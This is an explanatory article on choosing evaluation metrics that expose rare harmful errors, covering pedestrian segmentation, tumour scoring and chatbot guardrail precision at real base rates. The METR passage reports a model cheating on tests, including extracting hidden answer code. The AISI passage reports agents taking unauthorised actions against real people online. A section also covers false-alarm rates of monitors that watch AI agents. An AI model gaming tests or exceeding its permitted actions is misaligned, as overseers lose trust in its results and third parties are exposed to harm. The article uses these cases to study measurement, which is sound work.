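# Choosing evaluation metrics that reveal rare, safety-relevant errors in AI systems

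## What common scores count and how they miss a rare error

An evaluation metric is a number that summarises how closely a system's output matches the correct answers on a set of test cases. For AI systems that detect something, such as a pedestrian in a camera image, a tumour in a scan or a harmful request to a chatbot, the usual metrics are accuracy, precision, recall and a few measures of overlap. Developers use them to compare models and often to decide whether a model is fit for release. These metrics are all calculated from the same four counts, and all of them can be high for a system that occasionally makes an error that injures someone.

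### The four counts

A positive is a case that contains what the system must find. All other cases are harmless. The system flags some cases and lets the rest pass. An evaluator then compares its flags with the ground truth (the correct answers, which usually come from human annotators). Every case falls into one cell of a table called the confusion matrix.

| | System flags the case | System lets it pass |
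|---|---|---|
| Positive case | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Harmless case | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

A case may be a request, a patient or a whole image. In semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", each pixel is a case.

Suppose a frame from a car's camera has 1,000,000 pixels. A pedestrian covers 2,000 of them, and the rest are road. The prevalence, or share of positives (here, pedestrian pixels), is 0.2%. Three systems process the frame. The first produces a blank mask, which labels every pixel "road". The second produces a half mask, which covers 1,000 of the pedestrian's pixels and no road. The third produces an oversized mask, which covers the whole pedestrian and 2,000 pixels of road.

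| Score | Formula | Blank mask | Half mask | Oversized mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (here, pixel accuracy) | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 100% | 50% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
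| F1, equal to the Dice score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On accuracy, the system that is blind to the pedestrian ties with the one that finds all of him.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right. It is easy to compute and easy to explain, and where positives and harmless cases are about equally common it is a fair summary. The trouble with rare positives shows up once the formula is split into its two parts:

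accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

For the camera frame, pixel accuracy is 0.002 × recall + 0.998 × (1 − false positive rate). Going from missing the pedestrian entirely to detecting every pedestrian pixel raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.2% to zero, for example by no longer mistaking a little stray road paint for a person, raises it by about as much. These weights follow from the pixel counts, not from a judgment about how much each error matters. The same arithmetic applies to a safety classifier that reads a million requests, of which 2,000 are harmful.

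Real street scenes make this worse because the big classes are also the easy ones. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) observe in *Just Drive* that buildings and sky can dominate the pixel count, which hides errors on small classes. They add that in driving, the infrequent classes are often the most important for human safety.

In the 1880s the American forecaster Sergeant John Finley predicted, twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and he claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. The geologist Gilbert objected in 1884 that this figure did not account for how rarely tornadoes occur. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct about 98% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley's forecasts an improvement over random chance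 of only 36%, and a Hanssen and Kuipers score (recall minus the false positive rate) of 52%.

CAWCR points out a weakness in that last score: when events are rare, correct negatives dominate the table and the score approaches recall. The false positive rate has so many harmless cases in its denominator that it stays close to zero unless the forecaster raises a very large number of false alarms, so a moderate number barely lowers the score. Designers of image benchmarks encountered the same problem more than a century later.

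### What the other scores add and leave out

Recall measures how much of a harm the system found, which matters most when the harm is rare. It correctly drops to zero for the blank mask. But it doesn't count false alarms, so a system that labels the entire frame "pedestrian" has a recall of 100%.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really positive. It is low (0.2%) for the system that flags everything, but it doesn't measure misses. A system that marks only one pixel on the pedestrian's coat has perfect precision. Precision is undefined for the blank mask because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. If evaluation software substitutes a 1 or drops the image from the average without warning, the worst possible result can count as good or neutral.

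The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms but have different denominators. The oversized mask wrongly labels 2,000 road pixels as pedestrian. That is 0.2% of the 998,000 road pixels, a false positive rate that looks negligible, but it is half of the 4,000 pixels the system flagged, so precision is only 50%. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a flag needs precision, though it changes with prevalence.

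F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the smaller of the two. For the system that labels everything "pedestrian", the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.50, but F1 is 0.004.

IoU and the Dice score compare a predicted region with the true one. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas, and it equals F1 when the cases are pixels. The big advantage of both scores over accuracy is that neither formula includes true negatives, so adding another million pixels of correctly labelled road to the frame would not change either score.

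The two scores carry the same information about a single mask. Write U for the union, TP + FP + FN. Then IoU = TP / U and Dice = 2TP / (TP + U), and dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by U gives

Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.50 always corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so a Dice score from one paper can't be compared with an IoU from another without converting one of them. The two scores rank systems identically on any single image, but their averages over several images may rank them differently. Suppose system A has an IoU of 0.50 on both of two images, while system B has 1.00 on one and 0.05 on the other. Mean IoU ranks B higher (0.525 against 0.50), but mean Dice ranks A higher (0.67 against 0.55). This disagreement matters for a safety evaluation because B almost entirely missed its target in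 one of the two images.

IoU and Dice don't distinguish between kinds of error. The half mask and the oversized mask both have an IoU of 0.50, but a car that plans its path from the half mask may drive into the part of the pedestrian that the system missed, while a car that uses the oversized mask will probably brake early or swerve wider than it needs to. Precision and recall distinguish the two cases, so they are worth reporting next to any overlap score. Overlap scores also don't show where the wrong pixels are. They could be spread thinly along the outline, which boundary scores measure, or concentrated in a missing leg.

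### From pixel accuracy to mean IoU

Segmentation researchers moved away from pixel accuracy in two steps, both of which were taken in the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (VOC), a yearly competition in recognising twenty kinds of object in photographs. Everingham and Winn (2007) set out the scoring rule for that year's segmentation task in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*. For each class, the organisers divided the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number of pixels of that class in the ground truth, then averaged the results over the twenty object classes and the background. The score was therefore the average of the recall for each class, and the background counted for one twenty-first of it, however many pixels it covered.

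On the two-class camera frame, class-averaged accuracy gives the blank mask 50% (road 100%, pedestrian 0%), which reflects the missed pedestrian clearly better than 99.8% does. But it has the same weakness as the tornado score. With two classes, it equals (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, so false alarms on a huge background barely lower it. If a system marks the pedestrian plus 20,000 pixels of road, an area eleven times his size in total, class-averaged accuracy is 99.0%, but the pedestrian's IoU is 0.09. In the competition itself, an entry that labelled every pixel "car" would have earned a perfect score on the car class, at the expense of all the others.

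In 2008 the organisers replaced per-class accuracy with per-class IoU. Its average over the classes, mean IoU or mIoU, became the standard score in segmentation, including most street-scene benchmarks. Wang, Ahsan and colleagues (2022) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* that it "does not suffer from the class imbalance issue". This is true between classes, because each class counts once and correct background pixels no longer inflate a small class's score. Within a class, however, large objects still count more than small ones. Evaluators usually add up TP, FP and FN over the whole dataset and divide only at the end, which makes an object's influence on the result proportional to its area.

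Those areas differ enormously. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes two cars in the street-scene dataset Mapillary Vistas, one whose front wheel alone covers about 600,000 pixels and another that covers about 1,000 in total. Wang, Berman and colleagues also trained fifteen networks and scored them both by pooling pixels over the dataset and by averaging the IoU of each image. On the class "truck" in Cityscapes, a set of dashboard-camera images from European cities, DeepLabV3+ reached a pooled IoU of 84.94% but a per-image average of only 55.26%. UNet trailed DeepLabV3 by 16 points on the pooled score but by less than one point on the per-image score, because UNet struggles with large trucks close to the camera and copes well with small objects. Somebody who saw only the pooled scores would conclude that UNet is much worse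 at trucks in general.

Per-image scoring needs a rule for images that contain no truck. In tasks with many classes, Wang and colleagues leave such an image out of the truck average, even if the system marked a truck there. Wrongly marking a truck on an empty road therefore doesn't lower the truck score, although it does lower the score for "road".

Some pixels don't count in any version of the score. The VOC annotators marked a five-pixel band around each object as "void", because tracing edges exactly would have taken much longer, and the evaluation skipped void pixels. Skipping the band seems harmless for a general-purpose benchmark, but Everingham and Winn also applied the label to ambiguous or heavily occluded objects and to regions of objects too small to mark, such as crowds of people. A system could therefore fail on every distant crowd labelled void without lowering its score.

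### How an error can still stay hidden

Recall, IoU and Dice don't count true negatives, so a large number of true negatives can't inflate these scores as it can inflate accuracy. An evaluator who uses them can still overlook a rare, harmful error in at least six ways.

- The unit of count may be wrong: a system that marks half of each of two equally large pedestrians and a system that marks one whole and overlooks the other both have a pixel recall of 50%, and only a count of people tells them apart.
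- Most systems output a degree of confidence for each case, and a recall measured at one threshold need not hold at the threshold that the operators later choose.
- Large objects can outweigh small ones, so that a system which marks a near pedestrian of 50,000 pixels perfectly and overlooks ten distant ones of 500 pixels each still has a pooled IoU of 0.91.
- Unequal harms may carry equal weight: mistaking a pedestrian for "road" is worse than mistaking one for "rider", as Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei note, yet both mistakes take the same pixels from the pedestrian's recall.
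- An average can cover a weak spot, as with the baseline network that Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei trained on Cityscapes, whose mean IoU over seven categories was 79.1% while its IoU for humans was 66.5%.
- The test may be too small, since a system that misses one pedestrian in fifty has a 13% chance of getting through a test with 100 independent pedestrians without a single miss.

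## Defining the harmful error and the unit in which it is counted

It is safer to define the harmful error first, as an event that either happened or didn't, and then choose a metric that changes when it happens. An evaluator who starts with a metric tends to measure whatever it counts, even if that isn't the harmful error.

### Writing the error down as an event

A harmful error has to be defined as an event that evaluators can count, which "poor pedestrian segmentation" is not. "The system fails to detect a pedestrian in the car's path in time for the car to stop" is much closer, but evaluators still have to define several of its terms. For example, they have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter or a person half hidden behind a parked van. If a rule like the PASCAL VOC challenge's "void" label excludes the person behind the van from the evaluation, a system's failure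 to detect him is not counted as an error.

The definition of "in time" needs a number. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 21 metres. A system that first detects the pedestrian at 25 metres has therefore detected him in time, and one that first detects him at 15 metres has not, although their average scores over all the video frames may be close.

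Defining the harmful event also changes the test set. Each case is now an encounter between the car and one person, and people on the far pavement are no longer counted. For a chatbot with a safety classifier, the event might be "the classifier passes a harmful request and the chatbot gives a usable answer". The classifier's recall alone can't give the frequency of this event, because a missed request does no harm if the chatbot refuses it.

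The definition of an error can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

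| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same model on the same tasks has a horizon more than twenty times longer if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.

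Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring how long a task the model can finish within the rules. But if the harmful error is the cheating itself, none of the three horizons measures it. Under the standard rule, a model that cheats on every task it would otherwise have failed gets the same horizon as a model that fails those tasks honestly. Cheating needs its own count, with an attempt as the unit. METR found a higher rate of detected cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software, but it notes that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence that rate. The rate also excludes undetected cheating, which the 11.3-hour estimate counts as honest success.

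### Five pedestrians, one of them found

After the event comes the unit of count. Suppose a camera frame shows five pedestrians. One is close to the car and covers 40,000 pixels. The other four are far away and cover 400 pixels each. The system marks the near pedestrian perfectly and misses the rest, with no false alarms, so

IoU = 40,000 / (40,000 + 4 × 400) = 0.96

and the Dice score is 0.98. Pixel recall is 96%. If people are the unit, recall is one in five, or 20%.

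If the errors are reversed, so that the system finds the four distant people and misses the near one, IoU falls to 0.04 and the recall of people rises to 80%. Neither number alone is a good guide to danger here, because the system missed the person closest to the bumper. This is a reason to restrict the count to people in the car's path, as the event requires, in addition to counting people instead of pixels.

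Medical imaging has the same problem with small tumours. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) show a brain-tumour case in which recall is 0.94 when counted by voxel (a pixel of a three-dimensional scan) and 0.50 when counted by lesion. They also compare two predictions for an image with three objects. The prediction that finds only one object has a Dice score of 0.92, while the one that finds all three scores 0.79 because its outlines are rougher. Choosing the system with the higher Dice score would therefore mean choosing the one that misses two objects. Both examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

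### Scoring each object separately

The simplest fix is to divide the number of objects found by the number present. This requires a rule for what counts as found. A lenient rule accepts any overlap between the predicted and true objects, while a common strict rule requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

Counting objects also removes one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) points out that object detection has no true negatives, since nobody can count the non-pedestrians a system correctly left unmarked. Accuracy and the false positive rate therefore cannot be calculated for object counts, so an evaluator has to report false alarms another way, such as per image or per hour of driving.

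A plain count of objects does not measure how well the system marked each one. Jaus, Seibold and colleagues propose CC-Metrics in *Every Component Counts*, a procedure that applies familiar scores such as Dice to one object at a time. "CC" stands for connected component, a group of voxels that touch one another. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the separate objects in the ground truth. Two voxels belong to the same object if they touch at a face, an edge or a corner, directly or through a chain of other object voxels.
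2. Assign every voxel in the scan to its nearest object. This divides the scan into as many regions as there are objects.
3. Within each region, compare the predicted voxels with the true ones and compute the score.
4. Average the scores over the objects.

With Dice as the score and K objects, the result is

CC-Dice = (Dice₁ + Dice₂ + … + Dice_K) / K

If the five pedestrians stand well apart, this gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.20. Jaus and colleagues give an artificial example with three spherical tumours of different sizes. Missing the smallest leaves Dice at 98% but lowers CC-Dice to 66%.

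Jaus and colleagues tested how much this matters for real predictions by training four segmentation networks on two public sets of PET/CT scans, which combine a map of metabolic activity with an X-ray image of the body. Patients had an average of ten metastases in the first set, AutoPET, and two in the second, HECKTOR. All scores are percentages, and nnUNet has no HECKTOR result.

| Network | AutoPET Dice | AutoPET CC-Dice | HECKTOR Dice | HECKTOR CC-Dice |
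|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnUNet | 67.5 | 47.4 | – | – |
| Swin UNETR | 54.8 | 38.4 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| UNETR | 41.6 | 28.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| DynUNet | 33.5 | 30.5 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

On AutoPET, the best network scores 20 points lower on CC-Dice, which counts every tumour equally, than on Dice. UNETR leads DynUNet by 8 points on Dice but trails it by 2.5 points on CC-Dice. On HECKTOR the two scores agree almost perfectly, which Jaus and colleagues attribute to the small number of tumours per patient. The choice of unit can therefore reorder the models on one dataset and be irrelevant on another, and an evaluator can find out which applies by computing both scores.

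CC-Dice also hides some errors. It is an average, so a value of 0.50 could mean that the system half-covered every tumour or that it missed half of them entirely. A false alarm in the region of a missed tumour does not lower the score, because Dice is already zero there. A healthy patient's scan has no tumours to average over, so false alarms there need a separate count. Giving each tumour the same weight is also a medical judgment. Jaus and colleagues defend it by arguing that size and clinical relevance are uncorrelated, but where some misses are known to be worse than others, severity weights can replace the equal ones.

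In a photograph of a street, two people who overlap merge into one connected component, and ten pixels may be the width of a nearby person's hand or of a distant person's whole body. In a medical scan, separate tumours usually remain separate, and the distance between neighbouring voxels is constant. Jaus and colleagues designed their procedure for images with constant pixel distance. For images from a car's camera, annotators have to outline each person individually so that the evaluator can score each one.

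Some established object scores behave oddly exactly where a safety evaluation needs them. Panoptic Quality, a popular one, accepts a match only if the IoU is above 0.5. It then multiplies the average IoU of the matched objects by an F1 score computed on objects:

Panoptic Quality = (average IoU of matches) × TP / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

If a system marks two of three tumours perfectly but only a small part of the third, the third mask fails the 0.5 rule and counts as a false alarm, while the tumour counts as a miss. The score is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.67. If the system marks nothing of the third tumour, the false alarm disappears and the score rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.80. Jaus and colleagues saw this rise when they gradually shrank a predicted tumour until it was gone. A doctor would much rather have the partial mark, which at least draws attention to the right spot.

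### From one opportunity to a whole task

For systems that run over time, evaluators must also choose whether to count errors by each point at which the system can err or by whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) addresses this choice for monitors that watch AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Such a monitor may be able to raise a false alarm at every step, but a person who has to review interrupted tasks cares how many tasks the monitor interrupts.

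If the false-alarm rate at one opportunity is p, the chance of no false alarm is 1 − p. Over n independent opportunities it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of p = 5% per step, a monitor would interrupt 22.6% of harmless five-step tasks, 40.1% of ten-step tasks and 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. Keeping false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks requires a rate of 0.51% per step.

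Real steps are seldom independent. An agent working on a security report will use alarming words at every step, so a monitor that is wrong about the first step is likely to be wrong about the ninth. Gao gives limits that hold however the steps depend on each other: the rate per task is at least p and at most n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). For ten opportunities at 5%, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Narrowing that range requires a test that counts whole tasks, not more data on single steps. The test has to treat attempts at the same task as one unit, or it will overstate the amount of independent evidence.

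When one detection is enough, the miss rate can be much lower per pedestrian than per frame. Suppose a camera system misses pedestrians in 10% of frames, and each pedestrian appears in five frames before it is too late to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five frames is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the system misses the same people every time, for example because they wear dark coats or use wheelchairs, it misses one pedestrian in ten entirely. Recall per frame is 90% in both cases, even though the second system is far more likely to hit and kill someone.

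### Runs and actions in a test of AI agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to make this choice of unit in the summer of 2026. It ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

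| Unit of count | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 runs | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 |

The last row is an average number of events, not a percentage of actions. AISI's post doesn't give the total number of actions, which is needed to calculate that percentage. The percentage would make the result look milder. If the average run had 500 actions, for instance, the 19 would be 0.03% of all actions, and a developer could truthfully write that more than 99.9% of the agents' actions stayed within bounds. The share of affected runs is more useful to an operator deciding whether it is safe to start the agent, because one bad action can be enough to cause harm.

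The runs behind the 8.2% share were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The compounding formula assumes independence, so the 57% chance it gives of at least one affected run in ten is unreliable. The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' own filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The counts are good evidence that the behaviour can occur, and they show which model accounted for most of it in this test, but they are not an error rate for deployed agents.

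### Planting the error

Once the harmful error and the unit in which it is counted are defined, evaluators can easily check whether a candidate metric registers the error at all. They take the correct answers, introduce the error by hand, and recompute the metric. They then return to the correct answers and repeat the test with a harmless error that affects the same number of pixels, because a metric that falls by the same amount for both errors can't distinguish them.

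The table shows the test on the five pedestrians in a frame of 1,000,000 pixels. To keep the arithmetic simple, the near pedestrian is a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 400 high, and each distant one is 10 wide and 40 high. The last column is the average of the five pedestrians' individual Dice scores, which is CC-Dice applied to people.

| Planted error | Pixel accuracy | IoU | Dice | People found, any overlap | People found, IoU above 0.5 | Dice per person |
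|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Delete one distant person | 99.96% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Delete all four distant people | 99.84% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Trim 4 pixels off one side of the near person | 99.84% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Shift every mask 5 pixels sideways | 99.44% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.59 |
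| Label everything "road" | 95.84% | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Deleting four people from the output gives the same accuracy, IoU and Dice as trimming a thin strip off a fifth person, because each error removes 1,600 pixels. Scores that count people distinguish the two errors. IoU and Dice do expose a system that labels everything "road", so a metric can pass that basic test and still fail to distinguish four missed people from one trimmed outline.

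The row with the shifted masks shows how much the matching rule matters. A shift of five pixels hardly matters for the near pedestrian, but it halves the overlap with each distant one and lowers their IoU to 0.33. The system therefore misses four people under the strict rule and none under the lenient one. The lenient rule is probably right for a car that only has to brake, because a mask that is five pixels off still shows that somebody is there, but a surgical robot would need a different rule. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend a lower matching threshold for small objects.

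Jaus and colleagues compared ordinary Dice with CC-Dice by planting errors in the real AutoPET annotations. They deleted between one and ten metastases per patient, starting with either the smallest or the largest. Deleting the ten smallest barely changed Dice, whereas CC-Dice fell by a similar amount in either order. They also inserted false tumours, each the size of the patient's 25th-percentile metastasis, and these generally changed CC-Dice more than Dice.

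Evaluators can do the same with text by replacing one of 1,000 passing chatbot answers with a harmful one. The pass rate should drop from 100% to 99.9%. If it doesn't, the grading is at fault, and no choice of formula will fix it. Even if the rate does drop, people reading 99.9% may not react, whereas a count of harmful answers that rises from zero to one is harder to overlook.

Planted errors test a metric only against mistakes that someone thought to plant. They also tend to be simpler than real errors, since networks rarely miss one person and mark the others perfectly. Failure to register a planted error is therefore a good reason to reject a metric, but success is only weak evidence that the metric will reveal real errors.

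### The problem fingerprint

*Metrics Reloaded* is an attempt to make sure that evaluators think of the right questions. It covers tasks in which a system assigns categories to whole images, to objects or to pixels. Its central tool is the problem fingerprint, a questionnaire of yes/no and multiple-choice items about the task. The answers steer the user through a decision tree to a set of metrics. The items fall into five families:

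- the category of problem, such as classifying images, detecting objects or segmenting regions
- what the user cares about, for example exact outlines or unequal costs of errors
- properties of the objects, such as small size, large variation in size or a tendency to touch
- properties of the data, including rare classes and disagreement among annotators
- properties of the output, such as whether it includes confidence scores or can be empty

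The first family largely determines the choice of metric in the pedestrian example. The harmful event is a person who goes undetected, so this is a detection problem, even if the developer has trained a segmentation network. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend considering the task as object detection when the objects are small. If object sizes vary widely, small and large objects get separate results. If exact outlines matter, as in planning radiotherapy, the tree adds a boundary metric to the overlap score.

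Maier-Hein and colleagues insist that the choice of metric should depend on the problem, not on how the developers built the model. For example, training a network to maximise Dice is no reason to evaluate it with Dice. They also advise combining metrics from different families whose weaknesses differ, rather than relying on a single metric.

The recommendations come from a Delphi process, a method for reaching agreement among experts. A coordinating team writes a survey, the experts answer it, the team revises its proposals, and the cycle repeats. Between 2020 and 2022, a consortium of 73 experts took part in nine surveys and five international workshops, and the organisers also asked for comments on social media. Each of the framework's ten components needed more than 75% agreement to pass. All ten passed, and no more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any of them. The companion work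 by Reinke and colleagues used a similar process with 62 experts to collect 37 sources of error in the use of metrics.

This agreement among experts is useful for finding pitfalls, because a statistician and a radiologist notice different ones, and anyone can check a reported pitfall with a small example. It is much weaker evidence that the recommended metrics are the best available. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for showing quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another, and that they had no ground truth of "best metrics" to test against. The experts voted on recommendations that they had helped to develop. They also came largely from the fields whose habits the project wanted to correct. In 24% of the 138 image-analysis competitions that Reinke and colleagues examined, for example, the organisers had chosen metrics because they were common practice.

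The panel could also overlook things. Expected cost, a metric that lets users penalise some errors more than others, entered the framework only after outsiders suggested it on social media. For tasks that involve both detecting and outlining objects, the framework offers Panoptic Quality as an option, although this score rises when a system goes from marking a trace of a tumour to missing it entirely. Where misses are worse than false alarms, the simple calculation that shows this flaw should carry more weight than the panel's vote on Panoptic Quality.

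The framework is also a product of biomedical imaging. Maier-Hein and colleagues expect many of its recommendations to apply to other images, but allow that other fields may need items that their community didn't know about. For a camera on a moving car, one such item is how much time is left to brake. A good score on the right metric also doesn't prove that patients or pedestrians are better off. For medicine, Maier-Hein and colleagues leave that to a later clinical validation, which compares outcomes such as survival with and without the algorithm.

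## Choosing a threshold with precision and recall at the real rate of harm

Most detectors output a score for each case, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the detector flags a case. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common the harm is in actual use, but test sets often contain far more of it than real traffic.

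### The same classifier at two rates of harm

Suppose a developer tests a safety classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests to a chatbot. The classifier catches 950 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 50 of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate is 5%, and its recall, precision, F1 and accuracy are all 95%.

The developer then installs it in front of a chatbot that receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. (That rate is only an illustration. The real one depends on the product and on the kind of harm.)

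| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, so precision is 1.9% and F1 is 3.7%. Accuracy is still 95%, while a classifier that never flags anything would score 99.9%. The classifier is the same as before, but there are now 999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

The general relation comes from Bayes' rule. The chance that a flagged case is harmful equals the chance that a case is both harmful and flagged, divided by the chance that a case is flagged at all. Flagged cases are either true positives or false alarms, so

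precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

For the chatbot this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 1.9%. The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × (recall / false positive rate)

Here the last ratio is 95 / 5 = 19. On the balanced test, the odds before a flag are 1 to 1, so a flag raises them to 19 to 1, which is a precision of 95%. In real traffic, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to 19 to 999.

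| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 68% | 79% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 16% | 28% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 53 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 526 |

When harm is rare, better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests instead of 950 would raise precision from 1.9% to 2.0%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095% for half the flags to be correct. A test with 1,000 harmless requests is too small to tell whether the rate has fallen that far, because it would produce only about one false alarm at the lower rate.

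The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in use as in the test. Recall may be lower in use if real attackers are cleverer than the people who wrote the test. Results for safety classifiers show that the false positive rate can change much more than recall.

### What share of benchmark prompts is harmful

People who build benchmarks for guardrails, the safety classifiers for language models, determine, deliberately or not, what share of the test cases is harmful. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived over 1,000 safety rules from official policies in eight domains, such as finance and social media. They had language models write cases that break a rule, then rewrite each one into a safe case on the same topic, so about half the cases are harmful. They scored 19 guardrails by F1, recall and false positive rate.

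In the social-media domain, the guardrails' average precision was 70% and their average recall 48%. Kang and colleagues infer a "conservative bias", meaning that guardrails limit false alarms by letting more harmful cases through. That description fits the balanced test, where a single classifier with these averages would miss 52% of the harmful cases and flag about 20% of the safe ones, or roughly five misses for every two false alarms. On the million requests, the same rates would give 520 misses and about 204,000 false alarms, so the description would no longer fit. The false-alarm count is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's safe cases are deliberately difficult.

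*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, has a slightly larger share of harm, with 57% of its prompts unsafe. It sampled 1% of the prompts from a collection of harmful requests and attacks, and 1% from a collection of real conversations that its creators had labelled safe. The share of unsafe prompts therefore reflects the sizes of the two collections, not how often people ask for harmful things. *TRACE* defines the false positive and miss rates but uses F1 as its main score. At this share, a filter that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73%. Six of the 18 guardrails tested had a lower F1 on prompts.

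The clearest evidence comes from tests of the guardrail ARBITER on three test sets. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained ARBITER to write out a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before it decides. The table gives their results for the version they trained on the WildGuardMix dataset. Each test set's share of harmful prompts comes from solving the precision formula for that share. Setting the share to 1 in 1,000 in the same formula then gives the precision at that rate.

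| Test set | Harmful share (calculated) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 87.9% | 5.2% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 1.7% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 92.2% | 38.5% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 0.2% |

ARBITER has slightly better recall and a slightly lower false positive rate on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, yet its precision is 35 points lower, entirely because a smaller share of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful. On AEGIS2.0 it wrongly flags safe prompts seven times as often as on ToxicChat, but the large share of harmful prompts keeps precision and F1 respectable. F1 therefore ranks the ToxicChat result as the worst of the three, although it is the best when all three are compared at the same rate of harm.

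In the table, the false positive rate was 5% on one set of safe prompts and 38% on another, so an operator can't take the rate from a benchmark and put it into the formula. The operator needs to measure it on a sample of harmless requests from the system's own users, which is easy to collect because nearly all requests are harmless.

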